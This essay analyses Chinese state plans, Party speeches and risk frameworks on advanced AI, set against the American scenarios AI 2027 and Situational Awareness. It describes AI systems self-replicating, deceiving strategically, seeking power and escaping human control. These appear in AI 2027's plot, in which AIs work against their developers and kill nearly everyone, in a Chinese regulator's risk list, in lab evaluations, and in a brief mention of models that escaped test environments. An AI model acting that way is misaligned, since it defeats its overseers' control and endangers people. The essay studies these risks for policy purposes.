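# How Chinese-language writing imagines the future of advanced AI

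## Who writes about AI futures in China, and the terms they use

Chinese-language writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from government bodies, state academies, laboratories, companies, think tanks, universities and novelists. They disagree about how far AI will advance and how soon, and they write for different readers under different constraints. Little of their work is available in English, so many English-speaking readers know the Chinese side of the subject mainly from American accounts of a US-China race.

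Two documents from 2025 describe China's AI plans very differently. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April, tells a story in which Beijing gathers its best AI researchers into one national project, steals a leading American model and races the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. In August, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued an actual plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which is mostly about putting AI to use. It sets targets for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It proposes uses in crop breeding, health insurance, elder care and public tenders. It also supports frontier research, calling for better chips,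 new model architectures and very large computing clusters. But it sets no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual tasks, and the usual Chinese term for AGI does not appear in the original text, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025).

### The two American texts in the background

Chinese authors who respond to the English-language debate are usually responding to *AI 2027* or to *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series published a year earlier. In the series, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Fortune (2025) describes the work as a self-published, 165-page monograph.

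Aschenbrenner extrapolated from recent trends. Computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by another half, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. He also counted "unhobbling", the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models had gone from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. He then expected hundreds of millions of AGI copies to automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. If the resulting superintelligence gave its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, coming second would be a disaster, so he wanted the laboratories to stop leaking secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He expected a US government AGI project by 2027 or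 2028, followed by "an all-out race with the CCP" if things went well and war if they didn't.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story built on similar premises. The leading AI company is OpenBrain, an invented American firm. Kokotajlo and colleagues also invented its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to avoid singling out DeepSeek, Tencent or Alibaba. By mid-2026 China holds about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, DeepCent is about six months behind, and China's General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, starts to nationalise AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the US responds with cyberattacks. By autumn OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them. DeepCent is then two months behind, and that gap becomes the argument for continuing.

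The story has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, humans keep control. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. China's General Secretary, whose own safety researchers have frightened him, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the American President refuses. The two countries' AIs then make a deal and kill nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither path.

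### Plans, forecasts and scenarios

*AI 2027* and the State Council's plan are different kinds of document and should not be read as rival predictions. A forecast gives a date or probability for an event and can turn out wrong. A scenario describes one possible course of events in enough detail to examine how one thing leads to another. A plan sets out what someone is supposed to make happen.

*AI 2027* falls between the first two. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and say they aimed for "predictive accuracy", with separate forecasts supporting the story. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030. They also thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster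 than in the story. Criticism of the story's exact dates therefore doesn't address the forecasts themselves.

Readers can make the opposite error with Chinese plans, which can sound like forecasts in translation. The State Council's sentence on 2027 puts the year next to "超70%" ("exceed 70 percent"), with no word for "will" or "should". Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the rate "will exceed 70%". A report on the same guideline on the Chinese government's English-language site uses both "aims to achieve" and "expected to surpass" in one sentence.

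The State Council's plan is an instruction to officials. It is addressed to provincial governments and ministries, with the National Development and Reform Commission assigned to coordinate and everyone else to deliver results. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) moves the State Council's 70 percent target forward to 2026 and sets a target of 80 percent for 2027. These targets are better evidence of local officials' incentives than of how many people in Chongqing will use AI agents. The State Council also never defined the rate, which could be a share of people, firms or devices. Since its plan counts AI smartphones among the new devices, ordinary phone replacement might account for much of the progress toward the target.

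Plans of this type have continued to appear. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (31 July 2026) repeats the goal of more than 90 percent by 2030 and adds a goal of 250 billion yuan for the core AI industry. It dates from around the time the fictional General Secretary begins his nationalisation, in mid-2026. A city's five-year plan can't rule out a secret national project, but it does show what officials were still publicly telling one another to work on.

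### Who the authors are

The main kinds of author differ in how freely they can write and whom they are trying to reach. The table groups them only roughly, and many individuals belong in more than one row.

| Author | Independence | Main readers | What the text can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party and state bodies | None from the leadership, for which they speak | Officials who must carry out the text | Priorities |
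| State academies | The state pays them and often sets the question; experts can differ on technical points | Ministries, other scientists | What selected experts expect |
| Laboratories | Several of the largest have state backing; researchers sign their own papers | Researchers, funders, recruits | Research aims, and the signatories' personal views |
| Companies | They answer to owners, investors and regulators | Customers, investors, recruits | A sales position |
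| Think tanks and universities | Most have a state or Party body above them; room for debate varies by subject | Officials, academics, educated readers | Arguments that are open to discussion |
| Novelists | They choose their subject, but need a publisher willing and allowed to print it | General readers | What someone can imagine and publish |

All of these groups have some connection to the state. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a CSET survey of some 30 organisations, calls state involvement in Chinese AI ubiquitous. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which are central to AI in their cities, are both state-backed. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, from the newsletter Logogram, argues that prominent experts seldom contradict Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction,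 but have considerable leeway where the leadership has not yet settled its position. If so, a scientist's signed view is most informative early in a debate, before there is an official line.

Logogram's writer thinks Chinese warnings about AI are unlikely to be aimed at foreigners, because most of the statements behind the essay are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to wholly Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. The argument seems good, but it covers only three scientists, whom the writer picked because they had been vocal about safety, and it doesn't rule out domestic motives. One of the three, Zhang Bo, is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in warning about AI, though he may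 well believe every word of his warnings.

Company speeches need a similar correction in the opposite direction. When Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says "Our destination is AGI", his audience includes potential recruits and investors. Admissions of weakness deserve more weight. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a meeting at Tsinghua in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times more computing power than their Chinese counterparts, though this could also have been a request for help.

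The military's position is harder to determine. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, gave a full page to Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Both teach at the National Defense University, which trains the most senior commanders, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. They asked whether AGI could serve as the ultimate deterrent and whether humans could control it at all. The newspaper's editors check its contents against military and Party positions, so such questions were evidently acceptable in front of serving officers. It is unclear whether the high command shares the worries raised in the article. Its English translator, who thinks Western analysts have neglected it, found no follow-up in later military writing.

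The Chinese government's internal forecasts of AI are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether there are several or whether they contradict each other. Published plans can also be incomplete. Officials cut parts of Chongqing's 2025 plan, which is marked 本文有删减 ("this text has been abridged"). The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a Chinese state drive for AGI, but acknowledged that he had no view into the defence sector. The absence of AGI from a public plan is therefore decent evidence of what Beijing has told its officials to do, but weak evidence of what its leaders privately expect.

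### Two terms with two meanings

The first translation problem is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), the standard Chinese equivalent of "artificial general intelligence". 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 is an everyday adjective for something of general use, so the phrase can equally mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks instead of one.

A 2021 announcement by Alibaba shows how the choice of translation can change the meaning. In June of that year the company's research arm, the DAMO Academy, presented a model with a trillion parameters. In Hannas and colleagues' translation, Alibaba had "a goal of becoming the world's leading AGI model". The Chinese they print beside "AGI" is 通用性的人工智能, a slightly longer form of the phrase that literally means "AI that has generality". The goal could therefore also be translated as "becoming the world's leading general-purpose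 AI model", which would mean that Alibaba was launching a versatile product rather than trying to match the human mind.

Hannas and colleagues prefer the broader reading. After reviewing hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that 通用人工智能 usually refers to a search for more widely capable AI, which might end up below, at or above human level. They point out that the Beijing institute with the phrase in its name uses the English name Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Their conclusion is a weaker guide to current texts, partly because they already thought "AGI" a muddled concept and were glad to find a Chinese term that avoided it. They also wrote in July 2022, before ChatGPT, and Chinese founders have since started using the English abbreviation "AGI".

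Context often shows which sense a writer intends. Rong and Hu spelled out the Chinese phrase once and then switched to the Latin letters "AGI", and an editor's note above their article describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans, so the strong sense is clear. In an afterword on the same page, another editor, Ye Chaoyang, writes of AI moving from "specialized" to what the translator renders as "general-purpose AI", a natural choice given the contrast with "specialized". Policy documents often contain neither clue, which is one reason analysts can read the same documents and disagree over whether Beijing is racing to AGI.

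The second problem word is 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack and, in official use, from political threats). In its section on global cooperation, the State Council wrote 确保人工智能发展安全、可靠、可控, which CSET translates as "ensuring that the development of AI is safe, reliable, and controllable". "Secure" would be just as correct as "safe". "Safe" makes readers think of systems that malfunction or escape their operators, while "secure" makes them think of hackers, hostile states and forbidden content. The preceding words are about joint responses to the risks of AI applications, which favors "safe" but doesn't rule out "secure".

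The two meanings are harder to separate elsewhere in the plan. One paragraph on 安全 governance ranges from 安全生产 (workplace accident prevention) to 国家安全 (national security). CSET's translator used "safety and security" there and explained in a footnote that the rendering varies at the translator's discretion. The translator rendered a later heading, 提升安全能力水平, as "Boost security capability levels". The State Council lists opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination under that heading. English-speaking researchers would mostly classify these as safety or fairness problems, so "Raise the level of safety capabilities" would have worked at least as well. The Party's formula 统筹发展和安全, usually translated as "coordinate development and security", is similarly ambiguous. Counts of "AI safety" in translated Chinese policy therefore partly reflect translators' decisions.

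## "Development and security" in state plans and Party speeches

The formula 统筹发展和安全 is older than China's AI policy. It is part of the national security doctrine that Xi Jinping presented to the Party's new National Security Commission in April 2014, when he said that 发展是安全的基础，安全是发展的条件 (development is the foundation of security, and security is the condition for development). The doctrine covers food, finance and public order as well as military and intelligence matters, and AI was a late addition.

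The verb 统筹 (*tongchou*, "coordinate") means to plan several things together from above, which implies a planner who oversees both development and security and can shift attention between them. When Chinese officials talk about AI, especially to foreigners, they often say 发展和安全并重 ("equal weight for development and security") instead, but neither phrase includes a method for weighing the two.

### From first-mover advantage to equal weight

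The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017, the first national AI plan, presented security mainly as a reason to develop AI quickly. It noted that the leading developed countries treated AI as a way of 维护国家安全 ("safeguarding national security") and that China's own security situation had become more complex, and concluded that AI had to be a matter of national strategy. The aim was to build a 先发优势 ("first-mover advantage"). The plan also warned of risks and called for AI to be kept 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"), three adjectives that officials still use.

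According to China Justice Observer (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and be generally world-leading by 2030. These are the last years of three successive five-year plans, so they probably reflect the planning calendar more than anyone's estimate of when a capability would arrive.

Over the next few years, officials paired "development" with other terms. In 2019 a national expert committee issued *新一代人工智能治理原则*, principles meant to coordinate 发展与治理, "development and governance". The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China addressed to other governments in October 2023, used the phrase "equal weight for development and security". Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, repeated the phrase at the China Development Forum in March 2024 and cited the Initiative as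 an example of it, according to Liu Changjie's record of the session, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024).

In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to the CSET translators' introduction to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xinhua's official English report, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), gives the topic as "development and regulation". Xi wanted China to 占领先机、赢得优势 (seize the initiative and win the advantage) and AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

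He used 可控 ("controllable") in two senses at that session. In 安全、可靠、可控 it describes AI that people can control, while in 自主可控, which he applied to chips and basic software, it describes technology that China controls without depending on foreign suppliers. Matthew Johnson, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, translates the second phrase as "autonomous and controllable" in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). The translation is literal, but "autonomous" here refers to China, and a reader who knows the AI safety literature could easily think it describes an AI agent.

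The exact formula, 统筹发展和安全, does not appear in the two best-known AI documents of that summer. In the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, the Chinese government listed 发展导向 ("development-oriented") and 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") as separate principles. A month later, the State Council put 安全可控 last among five working methods in its "AI+" plan.

The Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in October 2025, repeat the formula, listing 坚持统筹发展和安全 ("persist in coordinating development and security") among six guiding principles for the whole economy. On AI, they call for seizing the "commanding heights" of industrial application. The plan itself, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, followed in March 2026. It describes the coming years as a time when opportunities and risks coexist and unpredictable factors are increasing. One part of the plan covers national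 security, with chapters on economic security and public safety.

Zhang Xinxin, Sun Nan and Gong Wen's Xinhua report *习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理* (2026) traced AI through the last three five-year plans. The 13th mentioned it, the 14th listed it as one of seven frontier research fields, and the 15th ordered the full implementation of "AI+". Flanders-China's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) counted more than 50 mentions in the draft of the 15th plan. AI has moved from the research chapters into the plan for the whole economy, where it falls under the formula of "development and security", which was not written with AI in mind.

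### What kind of future the formula assumes

Xi gave his fullest recent statement in July 2026, in his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026). He said that China gives development and security equal weight and follows AI's 趋势和规律 ("trends and laws"), so that AI, a "thousand-li horse" (a legendary horse that covers some 500 kilometres in a day), runs both fast and steadily. He also said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against 失控 (loss of control).

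That image implies that AI's development follows laws officials can learn, and that a competent rider never has to choose between speed and steadiness. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the plot depends on a vote in which the committee must choose between speed and safety. A Chinese official who accepts Xi's image can ask for better steering, but would find it much harder to say that the horse should stop, because stopping would suggest that the rider had lost control or never had it.

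High expectations of AI fit quite easily into this frame. At the 2024 forum, Wu said that ChatGPT and the video generator Sora had opened the way to 通用人工智能, and that the merging of technical approaches was speeding its arrival. The term is better translated here as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) than as "general-purpose AI", since general-purpose systems had already arrived. According to Liu's record, Wu also said that AI might surpass humans in some fields and threaten humanity's common interests. In response to this threat, he proposed exploring several routes to AGI while keeping AI under human control, but he did not suggest exploring them more slowly.

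Falling behind also counts as a security risk. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was an important means of 赢得全球科技竞争主动权, gaining the initiative in global technological competition. Zhang, Sun and Gong quote the passage again. An official who wants to postpone a model for security reasons can therefore expect a colleague to cite security as a reason to release it. Aschenbrenner reasoned in much the same way from the American side.

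Chinese leaders object when other governments make national security arguments about AI. In his Shanghai speech, Xi called on countries to oppose 泛化国家安全概念 (stretching the concept of national security) in AI. He named no country, though the description fits American restrictions on chip exports. But the State Council had itself treated AI as a matter of national security in 2017, so the disagreement is over whose security counts and what a government may do to protect it.

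The formula doesn't specify how to balance development and security, and leaves that to whoever applies it. The "AI+" plan comes closest to offering a method with the phrase 包容审慎、分类分级, roughly "tolerant and prudent, by category and grade". Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, expands on the phrase in a *People's Daily* article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026). For high-risk applications, he proposes safety assessments, testing, continuous monitoring and entry controls, with lighter measures for the rest, but someone still has to decide which applications are high-risk. The formula is convenient for the leadership because regulators can tighten or loosen the rules without contradicting it, which also makes it nearly useless for predicting what they will do.

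At a summit on Asian security in Shanghai in May 2014, Xi used a stronger version that leaves officials less discretion. He said that for most Asian countries 发展就是最大安全, "development is the greatest security", referring to poverty and regional conflict. In his April doctrine, each goal depended on the other, so an official could oppose a project because it endangered security. That objection is much weaker if development is itself security, because slowing development would then endanger security.

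The State Council did not use this variant in the "AI+" plan, but the idea behind it is still current. In December 2026 Xi told a conference in Guangzhou that a stronger China would bring more security to the world, as the Bulgarian site Fakti reported in *Xi Jinping* (2026). He meant China's development in general. Applied to AI, this is close to the computer scientist Gao Wen's remark that month that development matters more than anything else, reported in DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* (2026).

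### The "AI+" targets and the society they belong to

The "AI+" plan sets numerical targets for the steered future, 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Both apply to the 应用普及率 of 新一代智能终端、智能体等, roughly the "rate of application and spread" of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and so on". CSET's translation renders the same Chinese term as "penetration rate" in the first target and "adoption rate" in the second, so readers of the English might think that the later target measures something different.

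The State Council never defined the rate, but it listed the new-generation terminals: connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home devices and wearables, followed by 等 ("and so on"). It combines these terminals with software agents in a single percentage. The number could therefore rise because households bought smart watches or because law firms handed contract work to agents, and a forecaster would draw very different conclusions about AI from each. The plan also gives no figure for 2025, so readers cannot calculate from it how fast adoption has to grow.

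Local governments have repeated this ambiguity in their own plans. In Chongqing's "AI+" plan, officials used 普及率 ("penetration rate") for the 2026 target and 应用普及率 ("application penetration rate") for 2027. In the city's five-year AI plan, they changed "smart terminals" to "AI terminals". If a city reports success early, readers will first need to check what it counted.

In 2017 the State Council set a target for the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Zhang, Sun and Gong put it above 1.2 trillion in 2025, which would mean that China met the target five years early. But Xi, speaking three days after their article appeared, applied a similar figure of more than a trillion to 智能经济核心产业, the "core industries of the intelligent economy". If that category includes more companies than the old one, some of the reported growth came from the broader definition.

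The "AI+" plan sets no percentage for 2035. By then China is to have "fully entered" a new stage of the intelligent economy and intelligent society, in support of basically achieving socialist modernisation. The Party had set 2035 as the date for that modernisation long before the plan, and the goal for AI had to fit it.

The State Council describes a society much like today's China, with a great deal of AI added. Children learn with smart study companions and teachers. Everyone can have a good health assistant. AI helps care for old and disabled people and provides emotional comfort, all of which is meant to create a "warmer" intelligent society. Government offices identify what residents need and plan services before anyone applies. People still have jobs but share them with machines, and the State Council wants AI to fill posts that are dangerous or short of workers.

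The State Council also expects some disruption to employment. One sentence in the plan calls for 人工智能应用就业风险评估, which CSET's translator read as an instruction to use AI "in employment risk assessment". The phrase more naturally means assessing the risks that using AI poses to employment, because the sentence ends with a call to reduce the impact on jobs.

In the plan's paragraph on public order, the State Council proposes a single public safety system covering 自然人、数字人、智能机器人 (natural persons, digital humans and intelligent robots). AI is to support policing, disaster relief, social mobilisation and the monitoring of online information, and to help in "maintaining and shaping national security". Here AI is a means of providing security, and the risks of AI systems themselves become the main subject only in the last of the plan's 14 numbered items. The State Council doesn't describe a world in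 which AI does most of the research or AI systems hold power of their own.

Johnson reads the same plan very differently. He argues that Beijing treats frontier research and wide deployment as two parts of one strategy, and that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark" by building the plan around agents and foundation models. The first claim is well supported, since the plan backs both frontier research and AI tractors, and China doesn't have to choose between them.

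His evidence for the second claim is weaker, because several of the phrases he cites depend on how 通用 is translated. In June 2025, for example, China's industry ministry asked for a coordinated layout of 通用大模型和行业专用大模型. Johnson cites this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but the phrase contrasts "general" models with industry-specific ones, so "general-purpose large models" is the obvious translation. His local evidence is better. In 2023, Beijing's city government promised to explore new paths to 通用人工智能, including brain-inspired systems. That looks like a research aim for AGI in the strong sense, though it doesn't establish a national benchmark.

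### Does the formula slow anything down?

If "equal weight" is a real constraint, regulators should sometimes stop a product that planners wanted, as they did with companion chatbots. The State Council's "AI+" plan told officials to speed up the development of 陪伴型 ("companion-type") applications. Less than a year later, in July 2026, new rules on humanlike AI services took effect, and *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, July 2026) reported that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing features.

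Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the American think tank New America, visited Chinese technology companies that summer and found many worried about complying. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China", 2026), she writes that the rules address chatbots whose users might harm or kill themselves. Some companies went further than the rules required and removed their agents from app stores. Part of the slowdown therefore came from the companies' own caution, as one would expect when regulators leave open how to weigh development against security and firms don't want to discover the limit by crossing it.

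This case is hard to reconcile with the view that "development and security" is an empty slogan and that development always wins. The State Council had promoted the product by name and large companies were selling it, but security still prevailed. Sacks gives other examples of officials and judges responding to visible harm. Protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless cabs got the leadership's attention, and courts ruled in favor of people who had lost their jobs to AI.

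All of these cases, however, concern products already in public use, with harms that ordinary people could see. Further up the supply chain, the State Council orders faster progress on very large computing clusters in its "AI+" plan. That paragraph mentions 安全 only once, where it calls for the supply of computing power to be "green and secure". The final item on AI risks calls for forward-looking assessment, monitoring and emergency response. It sets no capability level at which a laboratory must pause, and no test that a model must pass before someone trains a bigger one.

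The position of the item on risks, last of 14, is weak evidence that the Party gives risks low priority, because Chinese plans commonly begin with goals and end with safeguards. The Five-Year Plan puts even national security, which the Party clearly cares about, in the 14th of its 18 parts. The missing thresholds matter more. On the published record, the formula restricts what companies may offer the public, and it has led to the removal of companion agents from app stores. But it does very little to limit how fast companies build more capable systems, which is the constraint that people worried about superintelligence are looking for.

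Official wording late in 2026 still varied with the occasion. On 23 September China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council to give development and security equal weight and to ensure that humans keep the final decision over military AI, as Yicai reported in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), delivered to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called AI an engine of growth, encouraged its "broad application" and did not mention its risks. He was addressing an economic forum, so the omission need not mean his priorities had changed since July.

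On 1 December Zhang Hongshi used a stronger word in *People's Daily*, writing that 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") was increasingly an important 前提, a "premise" or "precondition", of high-quality AI development. Taken literally, the word means that development should wait until this condition is met. The idea has precedent, since Xi called security the condition for development in 2014, in the same sentence in which he called development the foundation of security. But Zhang runs a provincial academy, and his article doesn't bind any ministry. The word would matter much more in a State Council document, particularly one that named a system and specified what its developers had to demonstrate before going further.

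## Loss of control in China's risk frameworks and Party journals

The State Council's published plans specify no point at which a developer must stop, but Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping human control. Their main text on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), which came out in September 2024. An expanded second edition followed on 15 September 2025.

TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency centre, issued the second edition. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), Beijing's chief internet and AI regulator. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the acknowledgments also list research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei, so some of the companies that the framework is meant to guide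 helped produce it. The framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The framework lists nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. The second edition is more specific than the first on four of the subjects that matter most for advanced AI.

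| Subject | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same sequence, now following a sudden "leap" in intelligence |
| Weapons | AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Extremists and terrorists could also get such knowledge through systems that retrieve documents |
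| Open-source models | Flaws in a foundation model can pass to models built on it | Open models can spread flaws widely and help criminals train "malicious models" |
| Jobs | A vague remark about changing traditional views of employment | Labour loses value and demand for traditional labour falls sharply |

The leap is the most interesting addition. In 2024 the drafters said only that they could not rule out an AI that would one day compete with humans for control. A year later they put a sudden and unexpectedly large jump in intelligence before the rest of the sequence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A regulator who expects gradual progress can plan to tighten the rules as systems improve, but a leap might leave no time for that. The idea resembles the intelligence explosion in English-language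 writing, in which AI speeds up AI research, although a leap could have other causes.

The drafters also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). An appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people make the final decision, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. These measures are better suited to the early part of the scenario, when an operator can still switch off a system running on the operator's machines. Later, the AI has acquired outside resources and copied itself.

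There is a similar mismatch on weapons. One countermeasure is to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. That would help keep a model from memorising dangerous knowledge, but it would do much less against retrieval, the new risk that the drafters identified. A retrieval system looks up documents when a user asks a question, so it could still find a dangerous paper even if its developer had cleaned the training data thoroughly.

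The countermeasure for open-source models is only a call for better assessment of how security flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, but they consider the passage the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. The government has generally supported such models, and Chinese companies have released many of them. A stronger measure would have to apply before release, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

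The passage on jobs is blunter than most official writing. The 2024 edition mentioned employment in one clause with fertility and education, as subjects on which AI was changing traditional views. The second edition said that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished". Only weeks earlier, the State Council had published its "AI+" plan, which described people and machines sharing work.

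### How the grading works

The second edition also introduced a scheme for sorting AI risks by category and grade, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Sector regulators are meant to adapt it to their own fields. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for the scheme.

Including intelligence as a factor matters because a scheme based only on use would treat a very capable model and a weak one alike if both answered customers' questions for the same bank. But a model still in training has no users and often no settled purpose, so two of the three factors are missing at the stage when a sudden leap might happen. Like most of the Chinese rules that companies already follow, the scheme works best for products.

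The history of the first edition suggests how guidance can turn into rules. In January 2025, four months after the framework came out, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of the standards had taken effect by that October, and the ones Sheehan and Singer mention are about labelling AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer also point out that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI regulations so far. This quick progress is therefore better evidence of how Beijing responds to deepfakes than of how it would respond to a model that copied itself.

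Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese officials, standards bodies and developers, and the standards that followed it make this more convincing than the view that it was written to impress foreigners. Both editions did come with official English translations, and the drafters present the first as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But they launched the second at China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, although a United Nations meeting the following week would have given them an international audience. The Chinese government used that meeting to present a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI.

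On 14 September 2026, Reuters still called the 2025 edition the newer of the two. Both editions had appeared in September, so a third could have come out later that month.

### Red and yellow lines at Shanghai AI Laboratory

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which includes stopping points. It divides severe risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Systemic risks come more from the spread of AI through society than from any single system.

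The framework has two kinds of threshold: yellow lines, which give early warning, and red lines, which mark risks that the developer must not accept. Below the yellow line a model is in the green zone, where the developer can deploy it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone the developer must strengthen protections and restrict deployment, and in the red zone it must suspend development, deployment or both.

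The work proceeds in six stages. Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to another machine and keeps running there, is a convenient example:

1. **Identification.** The developer recognises self-replication as a possible route to loss of control.
2. **Thresholds.** The developer decides in advance which test results would count as a warning and which would be intolerable.
3. **Analysis.** Testers examine the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes it possible. Here they would want to know whether the model can reach its own weights and a second computer, whether a user or the model's own behaviour starts the copying, and whether the model can complete every step.
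4. **Evaluation.** They compare the results with the two lines and assign the model to a zone.
5. **Mitigation.** The developer adds protections to match, for example by cutting off access to the weights, and tests again.
6. **Governance.** Managers decide who may approve deployment, who monitors the system afterwards and when to repeat the process.

The order of the first two steps matters because a company that sets its limit after seeing the results can always find a reason to put it slightly above them.

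In the same month, the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports tests of recent models in seven areas. No model was in the red zone. For both self-replication and strategic deception, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research and development. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

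Many of these models came from other companies and were already on sale, so the yellow results could not restrict their deployment. The results are also from mid-2025 and predate all the models that escaped test environments in the summer of 2026.

The laboratory bases its approach on what it calls the AI-45° Law, which holds that AI should advance along the diagonal of a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. This is very close to the Party formula of "equal weight for development and security", but the laboratory's framework also specifies what a developer must do when safety falls too far behind.

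### *Qiushi* on the intelligence explosion

The starkest of these warnings appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee. The article warned that in a 智能爆发, the usual Chinese rendering of "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. A burst need not involve AI improving itself, but the article's warning about human survival is the same in both readings.

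Matt Sheehan called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs acknowledges that other readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article does not call for a slowdown.

The two readings are compatible, and how much weight each deserves depends partly on who wrote the article. *Qiushi* prints texts of very different rank, from speeches by Xi to commentaries under pen names, and the related magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿) also invites scholars to contribute. In his summary, jacquesthibs attributes the warning to the journal and names no author. An article by a leader would be close to a policy statement, while one by a professor would show only that the editors considered the argument acceptable. Even that would be informative, because Party officials read the journal for guidance.

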